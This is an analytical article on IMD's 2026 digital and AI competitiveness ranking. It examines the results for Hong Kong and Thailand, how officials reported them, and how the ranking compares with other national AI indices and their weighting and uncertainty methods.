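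Within governance, Hong Kong ranks eighth for its regulatory framework and 50th for digital and AI governance. Its governance rank of 34th implies that it also ranks around 50th for public leadership. In values, it ranks sixth for societal attitudes, so its ranks for trust and cybersecurity must average out near the middle of the table. Cybersecurity was already a weakness in IMD's 2025 report, which ranked Hong Kong fourth. That report noted poorer results on the government's cybersecurity capacity and the legal framework for privacy, according to *Hong Kong jumps to 4th in digital competitiveness ranking* (Mycroft, 2025).

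### Policy problem or choice of indicators?

A low rank can mean that an economy has a problem, or that IMD chose indicators on which it does badly. Comparing the WDAIR with IMD's general ranking from June helps distinguish the two. In June, IMD (2026) ranked Hong Kong second in the world for government efficiency and called this its "defining competitive strength". Five months later, IMD ranked it 34th for governance. Thailand was 32nd for government efficiency in June, according to Xinhua's *Thailand climbs to 26th in world competitiveness ranking* (2026), and is now 55th for governance.

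The results differ because the two factors measure different things, not because either government deteriorated that much over one summer. *Hong Kong ranked 2nd most competitive economy worldwide* (李, 2026) reported that Hong Kong came first for tax policy and business legislation in June. Low taxes do not raise a score on digital governance, but good business law does help, and it probably accounts for much of Hong Kong's eighth place for its regulatory framework.

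Hong Kong's 50th place for digital and AI governance is harder to judge. It ranks only five places above Thailand on this measure, but 42 places above it on the regulatory framework. Part of the low rank may reflect IMD's choice of indicator. Hong Kong has mostly relied on voluntary guidelines for AI, and a count of AI laws excludes these, however many companies follow them. Missing data could also affect the rank. Hong Kong is not a member of the United Nations, so several UN indices do not score it separately, and IMD may have had to estimate those scores.

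The indicators do not fully explain Hong Kong's result. 森焱 reports that IMD's governance measures emphasise transparent regulation and the protection of consumers and citizens. Hong Kong has a real gap in that protection. Legislators passed its privacy law in 1995, but thirty years later the section restricting transfers of personal data abroad had still not come into force.

Thailand's governance result looks more like a policy problem because it is consistently low. All three sub-factors rank between 50th and 59th, and Thailand is in the bottom half of the table on more than half of the governance indicators. The June results, although better overall, also included weaknesses in transparency and corruption, according to ThaiPR.NET's *“TMA” ชี้ไทยยังเปราะบาง* (2026). Executives had become less confident in business legislation. The two rankings probably share survey answers, but the June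 results still suggest that the problem is wider than AI.

#### Four Thai indicators

Thailand ranks seventh for its share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but does badly on employment in science and technology. The association calls this an important gap, and it probably is one. Thailand trains people for jobs that are too few or pay too little. Part of the gap could also arise because the first indicator is a share of graduates and the second is presumably a share of all workers, nearly a third of whom are in agriculture.

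Thailand's sixth place for the stock-market value of IT and media companies is a weaker guide to the country as a whole than it seems. Much of that value probably belongs to one company, Delta Electronics (Thailand), which makes power supplies for data centres and was the most valuable company on the Thai exchange in 2025. A rise in Delta's share price could raise Thailand's technology score even if the country built and bought no more AI systems than before.

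The association also names "Government Social Media Monitoring", on which Thailand ranks 60th, as a weakness. The indicator very likely comes from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that asks experts on each country how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media. V-Dem gives worse scores for more surveillance. If it is the source, the weakness is too much monitoring rather than too little, and Thailand's government could reduce it by monitoring less.

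The fourth indicator, the Network Readiness Index, is puzzling. The association says Thailand ranks 61st of 70 on it, but Thailand ranked around 40th of 133 economies in the index itself in 2024. An economy ranked 40th worldwide can't be 61st in a group of 70. Perhaps IMD uses only one component of the index, or someone copied the wrong figure into the release. The figure is not a sound basis for policy until this is clear.

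Small differences in rank need no explanation. Thailand's 33rd place for education and 35th for talent are practically the same result, because scores in the middle of the table are close together.

### How 12th place cancels out 59th

Thailand ranks 12th of 70 economies for capital and AI investment and 59th, or 12th from the bottom, for public leadership. In the bell-curve model, the first result is 0.98 standard deviations above the mean and the second is 0.98 below it. Because all sub-factors have equal weight, Thailand's overall score is about what it would be if it were average on both.

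Investment pays for networks and data centres, while public leadership is about what the government itself does with technology. Suppose a Thai hospital wants software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Investors can supply the computing power, but the hospital also needs to know whether it may use patients' records, and it needs public systems that can exchange those records safely. Building another data centre wouldn't meet either need.

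The choice of formula can change how two economies compare. Suppose investment and leadership are each rated from 0 to 1, and the benefit to the economy is their product. An economy rated 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.16, while one rated 0.5 on both gets 0.25, about 56% more. A simple average gives both economies 0.5.

Multiplication probably exaggerates the problem, though. A bank or an online shop can introduce AI without much help from ministries, and Thailand ranks 26th for AI adoption, well above what you would expect from its public leadership. This fits IMD's assumption that digital change happens mainly inside companies. Weak public leadership should matter most in health care, education and other services where the state is the main provider or customer.

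In the model, Thailand would rank about three places lower overall if it were 43rd for investment instead of 12th. Raising its governance rank from 55th to 23rd, the same as its technology rank, would move it up about eight places.

### Who announced what

The Hong Kong government's notice, *港數碼人工智能競爭力全球排第11* (2026), lists the three factors in the top ten and the three sub-factors in first place, but leaves out governance and values. 香港文匯報's *數碼及人工智能競爭力 香港全球排名第11位* (2026) adds that Hong Kong ranked between ninth and 16th in the recalculated results for 2022 to 2025. That range is useful context and makes 11th place look normal, but the article omits that ninth place was the most recent of those results.

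The Hong Kong government has drawn much the same conclusion from different ranks. In 2024, when Hong Kong was seventh, a spokesman said IMD recognised it as "one of the most digitally competitive economies in the world" (Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong rose to rank seventh globally in digital competitiveness* (2024)). The government repeated the phrase when Hong Kong came fourth (Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong rose to rank fourth globally in digital competitiveness* (2025)) and used nearly the same words when it came 11th in 2026. The government has also reported factor ranks selectively before. In 2024 it gave the ranks for Hong Kong's two best factors and said only that the third had improved. In 2025, when all three were in the top ten, it gave all three ranks.

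Old results can also stay in use for years. The June fact sheet from Brand Hong Kong (2026), the government's promotion programme, still listed Hong Kong's third place in a 2020 digital index alongside its fourth place in IMD's 2025 ranking.

The Thailand Management Association took the opposite approach. It said in its headline that the main challenge was to improve rules and trust as well as to invest in AI, and it named governance and values as the bottleneck. It had been just as critical in June, when Thailand rose from 30th to 26th in the general ranking. Its chairman, Teeranun Srihong, warned of structural weaknesses and noted that Vietnam, ranked for the first time, was only one place behind.

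This makes the association more informative than Hong Kong's government, but not neutral. It represents management and business, so when it stresses governance it is mostly criticising others, whereas Hong Kong's government would have had to criticise itself. Thailand ranks 48th for business agility, which concerns companies themselves and is lower than its rank for values as a whole. The association reports this result but does not include it in the bottleneck.

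Saudi reports listed high rankings on single indicators, which is even more selective, because with 88 indicators nearly every economy can find a few on which it ranks high. A reader of any such announcement should first check which factors it leaves out.

### What each body proposes

Hong Kong's government mostly plans to add to areas where the city is already strong. Its largest project is a data park at Sandy Ridge, near the border with Shenzhen, which is due to be fully operating by 2032. The park would provide 180,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), 36 times what Hong Kong has now. The government also subsidises researchers' use of powerful computers, supports public research institutes, and is improving a scheme that helps small companies pay for AI and cybersecurity tools.

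Some of the measures could help with public leadership. A government team has started 30 projects that use AI to make 13 departments more efficient, and residents use the government's online service, iAM Smart, more than 220,000 times a day. The government mentions risk management as part of its support for the AI industry but proposes no new AI rules. *2026年世界数码及AI排名出炉 香港三项指标摘全球第一* (戴, 2026) reports that Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, said the first places reflected solid foundations in training, research and business use.

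The association in Thailand can only make recommendations. In June it urged reforms of skills, law and productivity, measures against the energy crisis, a campaign to attract foreign high-tech investment, and faster use of AI to make up for missing skills. In November it called for better rules and more trust. The November advice fits the factor results better, because more investment would add to a sub-factor in which Thailand already ranks 12th.

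### Do rankings change what governments do?

Hong Kong's plans are poor evidence that IMD's rankings influence government policy. The government's 2025 statement, issued when Hong Kong had just risen to fourth, already included the Sandy Ridge site, the AI subsidies and the new research institutes. The government seems to present its existing programme in response to whatever rank IMD publishes.

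Rankings can have effects, however. The best-studied example is the World Bank's Doing Business, which compared business regulation across countries. *The Power of Ranking* (Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed regulations in response to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. India made a particularly determined effort, rising from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, and also began ranking its own states.

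Some of this effort can go into raising the score instead of fixing the underlying problem. Doing Business measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in two cities could raise the rank of a country of more than a billion people. Changing a written rule may also do little in practice. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared Doing Business's estimates of how long official procedures should take with the times companies reported, and found almost no relationship between them.

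Organisations that produce rankings can also come under pressure. The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in 2021 after investigators found irregularities in the data. In the 2018 edition, staff had changed China's figures so that it ranked 78th instead of 85th, after Chinese officials complained and senior managers pressed for a better result.

IMD's ranking gets less attention than Doing Business did, and no comparable study of its effects exists, so it probably influences governments less. But it offers similar shortcuts. Hong Kong could turn some of its voluntary AI guidelines into short laws, and Thailand could pass several narrow AI acts instead of one good one. Such laws would bring little reward, since even a rise from 55th to 30th on the whole sub-factor of digital and AI governance would lift Thailand only about two places overall in the model. Reducing surveillance of social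 media would gain even less because it would improve only one indicator, but Thai internet users would notice the difference.

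## How the result compares with other national AI rankings

Several other organisations rank countries on AI or digital readiness. A WDAIR rank is more believable if these organisations use different indicators and still reach a similar result. The table compares six economies and includes their rank on each of the four pillars of the Network Readiness Index (NRI). The Stanford ranks are from Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, which lists only the top five.

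| Economy | WDAIR 2026 | NRI 2025 | Technology | People | Governance | Impact | Stanford 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| Singapore | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 6 or lower |
| China | 7 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 6 or lower |
| South Korea | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 12 or lower | 34 | 27 | 27 | 31 | 55 | 6 or lower |

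### What each index counts

The Portulans Institute's *Network Readiness Index 2025* (2025) measures digital society in general. It covers 127 economies with 53 indicators, grouped into four equally weighted pillars. Only three indicators are specifically about AI, and together they make up about 6% of the total weight. Nine indicators on quality of life and sustainable development, such as happiness and clean energy, make up about 17%.

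Stanford's index focuses much more closely on AI. The 2024 version covered 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, weighted by a panel of experts (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). The indicators include AI journal articles, private investment in AI and AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The latest release, from November 2025, uses data up to 2024, and an update is planned by the end of this year, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

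The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well governments can use AI in policy and public services. The 2025 edition covers 195 governments with 69 indicators in six groups, from policy capacity to resilience. Governance, data and skills divide countries more than technology alone does, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*.

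The nearest equivalent for responsible AI is the index of AI and democratic values by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). It scores countries on about a dozen questions, such as whether a government has endorsed the OECD's AI principles and whether the public can take part in making AI policy. It does not measure investment or technical strength.

### Where they agree

The United States ranks first in the WDAIR, the NRI and Stanford's index. It also led Oxford Insights' 2024 edition, ahead of Singapore and South Korea. Eight economies are in the top ten of both the WDAIR and the NRI. Canada and China complete the WDAIR's top ten, and Germany and the United Kingdom complete the NRI's.

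Switzerland ranks ninth in both the IMD ranking and the NRI. The detailed results also match, which is stronger evidence of agreement than the shared rank. IMD places Switzerland first for its general regulatory framework but much lower for digital and AI governance, while the NRI places it sixth for regulation but 63rd for cybersecurity.

South Korea ranks tenth in both the IMD ranking and the NRI, but this looks more like a coincidence. One edition earlier, the two rankings placed it 13 places apart. It has since fallen from fifth to tenth in the NRI, according to Portulans Institute's *United States, Finland, and Singapore retain top three spots*, and risen from 18th to tenth in IMD's recalculated figures.

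The rankings also differ on South Korean governance. South Korea is 27th in IMD's governance factor and 20th in the NRI's governance pillar, while CAIDP places it among its five leaders. The first two rank its rules fairly similarly, at 33rd for regulatory framework in the WDAIR and 38th for regulation in the NRI. But the NRI also counts inclusion, meaning small gaps between rich and poor or men and women in the use of digital services, and South Korea ranks seventh in the world on that. CAIDP judges policy and rights, so managers' complaints about the rules don't lower South Korea's score.

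Saudi Arabia's results depend heavily on what an index counts. It ranks first in the Middle East and North Africa in Oxford Insights' 2025 index, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Tops MENA in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. It ranks eight places behind the United Arab Emirates in the NRI, partly because it is 110th for sustainable development, which includes women's economic opportunity and clean energy.

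Egypt is a more extreme case. It ranks 88th of 127 in the NRI but 51st of 195 in Oxford Insights' index, where it scores a perfect 100 for policy capacity, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. Its overall score is 57.5, so if the six groups have equal weights, Egypt averages only 49 on the other five. A government can probably score highly for policy capacity by writing good strategies, which is quicker than building data centres or training staff.

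### Why China is second, seventh or 24th

China's rank varies the most. This isn't because the NRI covers more economies, since all 23 economies ranked above China in the NRI are also in the WDAIR.

China ranks 24th in the NRI because it does less well on the governance and impact pillars than on the other two, technology and people, where it ranks 12th and sixth. If economies were ranked by the sum of their ranks on technology and people alone, China would come eighth, almost the same as in the WDAIR.

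Within governance, China ranks 36th for trust and 38th for inclusion but 106th for regulation, which covers overall regulatory quality, telecoms rules, rules for new technologies, e-commerce law and legal protection of privacy. Within impact, it ranks 17th for economic effects but 60th for quality of life, which includes happiness, income inequality and freedom to make life choices. None of IMD's known indicators is similar to these last three, and IMD's governance factor has only a fifth of the weight in its ranking.

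Stanford's index favours China because larger countries tend to score better in it. Users can compare countries by totals or per person, according to Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* (2024). India's third place in the main ranking suggests that totals count heavily, since India would hardly rank that high per person. China also produces a lot of AI research and many AI models, regardless of how its privacy law is judged.

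A Chinese state institute publishes an index with Peking University that covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. It gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026). Stanford's index gives the United States almost the same score, 78.60, but China only 36.95. China's higher score in the Chinese index is weak evidence of home bias, because that index also gives the third-placed country nearly twice as many points as Stanford's does. China has 1.5 times the score of third place in the Chinese index and 1.7 times in Stanford's.

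Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in a telecoms trade publication, ranks countries by how well they put AI to work in factories, ports and hospitals. On this measure, the United States loses its lead and comes tenth, with China first and South Korea second.

### The Network Readiness Index inside IMD's ranking

The WDAIR and the NRI have similar top tens, but the two rankings are not fully independent. According to RYT9, the NRI is one of IMD's 88 indicators, added this year to the efficiency factor. An economy's NRI result therefore counts towards its WDAIR result.

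The direct effect is very small because an average indicator has about 1.1% of the weight. If IMD's other indicators had nothing in common with the NRI, the NRI indicator would create a correlation of only about 0.02 between the two rankings. It's also unclear whether IMD uses the overall index, given Thailand's puzzling 61st place on this indicator.

Shared statistics matter more, because an error in one would skew both rankings in the same direction, and comparing the rankings would not reveal it. Both count spending on research and development and investment in telecommunications. South Korea's research spending, for example, helps it directly in the WDAIR and again through the NRI.

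Both also tend to favour rich economies. In the NRI, a simple curve based on GDP per person accounts for 78% of the variation in scores. Any two indices that follow income this closely will place Denmark above Peru, even if neither measures AI well. Agreement about economies with similar incomes is more informative, but the two indices agree less about those.

Oxford Insights used the NRI as a source for the 2024 edition of its AI readiness index, according to *Data Critique*. IMD's new indicators include an "AI readiness index", which could be the same one. If it is, and Oxford Insights still uses the NRI, the same research spending may enter IMD's ranking by three routes.

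The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which audited the NRI, advises against using one composite index inside another, partly because the final score becomes harder to interpret. The NRI has this fault too, since six of its 53 indicators are composite indices or parts of them.

### How a small change of weights can reverse two economies

Perhaps the most common criticism of composite indices is that their weights are arbitrary. IMD gives societal attitudes the same weight as AI adoption, although there is no theoretical basis for treating them as equally important. Equal weights are easy to explain and look neutral, but they are as much a choice as any other weights.

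Suppose two invented economies have these scores on five factors:

| Factor | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 60 | 80 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 90 | 72 |
| Efficiency | 85 | 78 |
| Workforce development | 80 | 76 |
| Values | 70 | 77 |
| Average with equal weights | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Average with governance at 24% and technology at 16% | 75.8 | 76.9 |

With each factor weighted at 20%, A leads B by 0.4 points. Moving four percentage points of weight from technology to governance lowers A's score by 0.04 × (90 − 60), or 1.2 points, and raises B's by 0.04 × (80 − 72), or 0.3, which puts B ahead by 1.1. Moving just over one percentage point is enough to put B ahead.

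If one country scores higher than another on all five factors, it ranks higher whatever the weights. This is why Singapore's second place is probably safer than most. In the bell-curve model used earlier, South Korea and Hong Kong have practically equal averages, but South Korea is stronger in technology and Hong Kong in workforce development. Moving even one percentage point of weight from technology to workforce development would put Hong Kong ahead in the model. South Korea's place in the top ten, which its government celebrated, may therefore depend partly on how IMD weights the factors.

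Changing the indicators can have a similar effect. In Stanford's 2024 release, the United Kingdom was third and India fourth for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) refined and shortened the list of indicators for the next release, which ranks the United Kingdom sixth and India seventh for the same year.

### Correlated indicators

Another criticism is that many indicators measure nearly the same thing. If an index contains three measures of internet access that always rise and fall together, internet access has three times the weight its makers may have intended.

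Overlap between pillars is a problem in the NRI. The correlations between its four pillars range from 0.84 to 0.90, and a single underlying dimension accounts for 90% of the variation between them. The JRC suggests that a shorter list of indicators might work as well.

But this criticism weakens the one about weights. If economies that score well on one part also score well on the others, the weights hardly matter. When the JRC replaced the NRI's simple average of pillars with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores, economies moved by only one place on average.

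The WDAIR is probably more sensitive than that. The NRI includes very poor economies such as Burundi, which ranks near the bottom on everything, and this strengthens the correlations. IMD's 70 economies are richer and more alike. Their strengths also vary a lot, judging by South Korea's third and 27th places and Hong Kong's second and 34th.

### Ranks without margins of error

Economies with nearly tied scores can have very different ranks. Singapore ranks third overall in the NRI but 72nd for e-commerce legislation. That indicator has only five levels, and Singapore is one level below the 71 economies that share the highest.

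Missing that level lowers Singapore's score on the indicator by 25 points out of 100. The indicator has a sixtieth of the total weight, so Singapore's overall score is 0.42 points lower. Singapore trails second-placed Finland by 0.36 points, so it would have ranked second if it had reached the top level. The JRC singles out this indicator because it distinguishes poorly between economies.

The standard guide to such problems is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the JRC. It recommends checking how the indicators correlate, then testing the ranks in two ways. The first, uncertainty analysis, is to vary several choices at once, thousands of times if necessary, and record how far each rank moves. The second, sensitivity analysis, is to change each choice separately to find out which matters most.

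The JRC did both for the NRI. It ran 1,000 simulations, varying the treatment of missing data, the common scale, the averaging method and the pillar weights, which it changed by up to a fifth. The ranges below leave out the highest and lowest 5% of results.

| Economy | NRI rank | Median rank in the simulations | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1–9 |
| Singapore | 3 | 6.5 | 2–10 |
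| Switzerland | 9 | 7 | 5–9 |
| South Korea | 10 | 10 | 10–16 |
| China | 24 | 26 | 22–33 |
| Saudi Arabia | 34 | 34 | 33–35 |

Even the United States' first place is less secure than four consecutive wins suggest. The method of putting indicators on a common scale had the biggest effect on the ranks. When the JRC used only each economy's position on an indicator and ignored the gaps between economies, they moved by 3.5 places on average. This probably explains the wide range of US ranks, because the United States leads some indicators by enormous margins, which count for little if only the order matters.

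These ranges are still too narrow as margins of error because they don't account for errors in the data or for the choice of the 53 indicators. The NRI, for example, measures the cloud computing market in dollars, which favours large economies. The JRC shows that dividing this figure by GDP removes seven of the top ten economies on that indicator.

#### What IMD publishes

IMD gives no uncertainty or sensitivity analysis on its method page for 2026, and no ranges around the ranks. This seems to be its normal practice, since its 2024 report gave the method a single page and listed no audit in the table of contents (IMD, 2024).

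IMD's recalculation of the 2025 ranking under the new method is the closest thing to a test of how much the weights matter. But IMD changed the structure and the indicators together, so the result doesn't isolate the weights' effect. IMD already has the data to run a proper test in an afternoon.

### The best case for such rankings

Despite these problems, the JRC finds the NRI reliable enough to support meaningful conclusions. An index can distinguish ninth place from 40th well even if it distinguishes ninth from tenth poorly. Nine of the NRI's top ten stay in the top ten even at the worst rank in their ranges, and 16 of the top 20 stay in the top 20. The rankings under the alternative methods all correlate with the published one at 0.99 or higher.

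Using many indicators also reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each of 88 equally weighted indicators had an unrelated error of one standard deviation, their average would have an error of about 0.11 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't remove errors that many indicators share, such as those caused by managers who mark generously.

The strongest argument for these rankings is probably that people will compare countries anyway. A minister who says his country is behind on AI has also weighed investment against skills and laws, but nobody can check how. With an index that has published weights, others can find and correct the errors.

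Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* goes furthest in letting users change the default weights and see the new ranking. IMD could let users do the same with its 15 sub-factors. A government that cares twice as much about AI adoption as about societal attitudes could then see its country's rank under those weights, and a sceptic could check how easily that rank changes.
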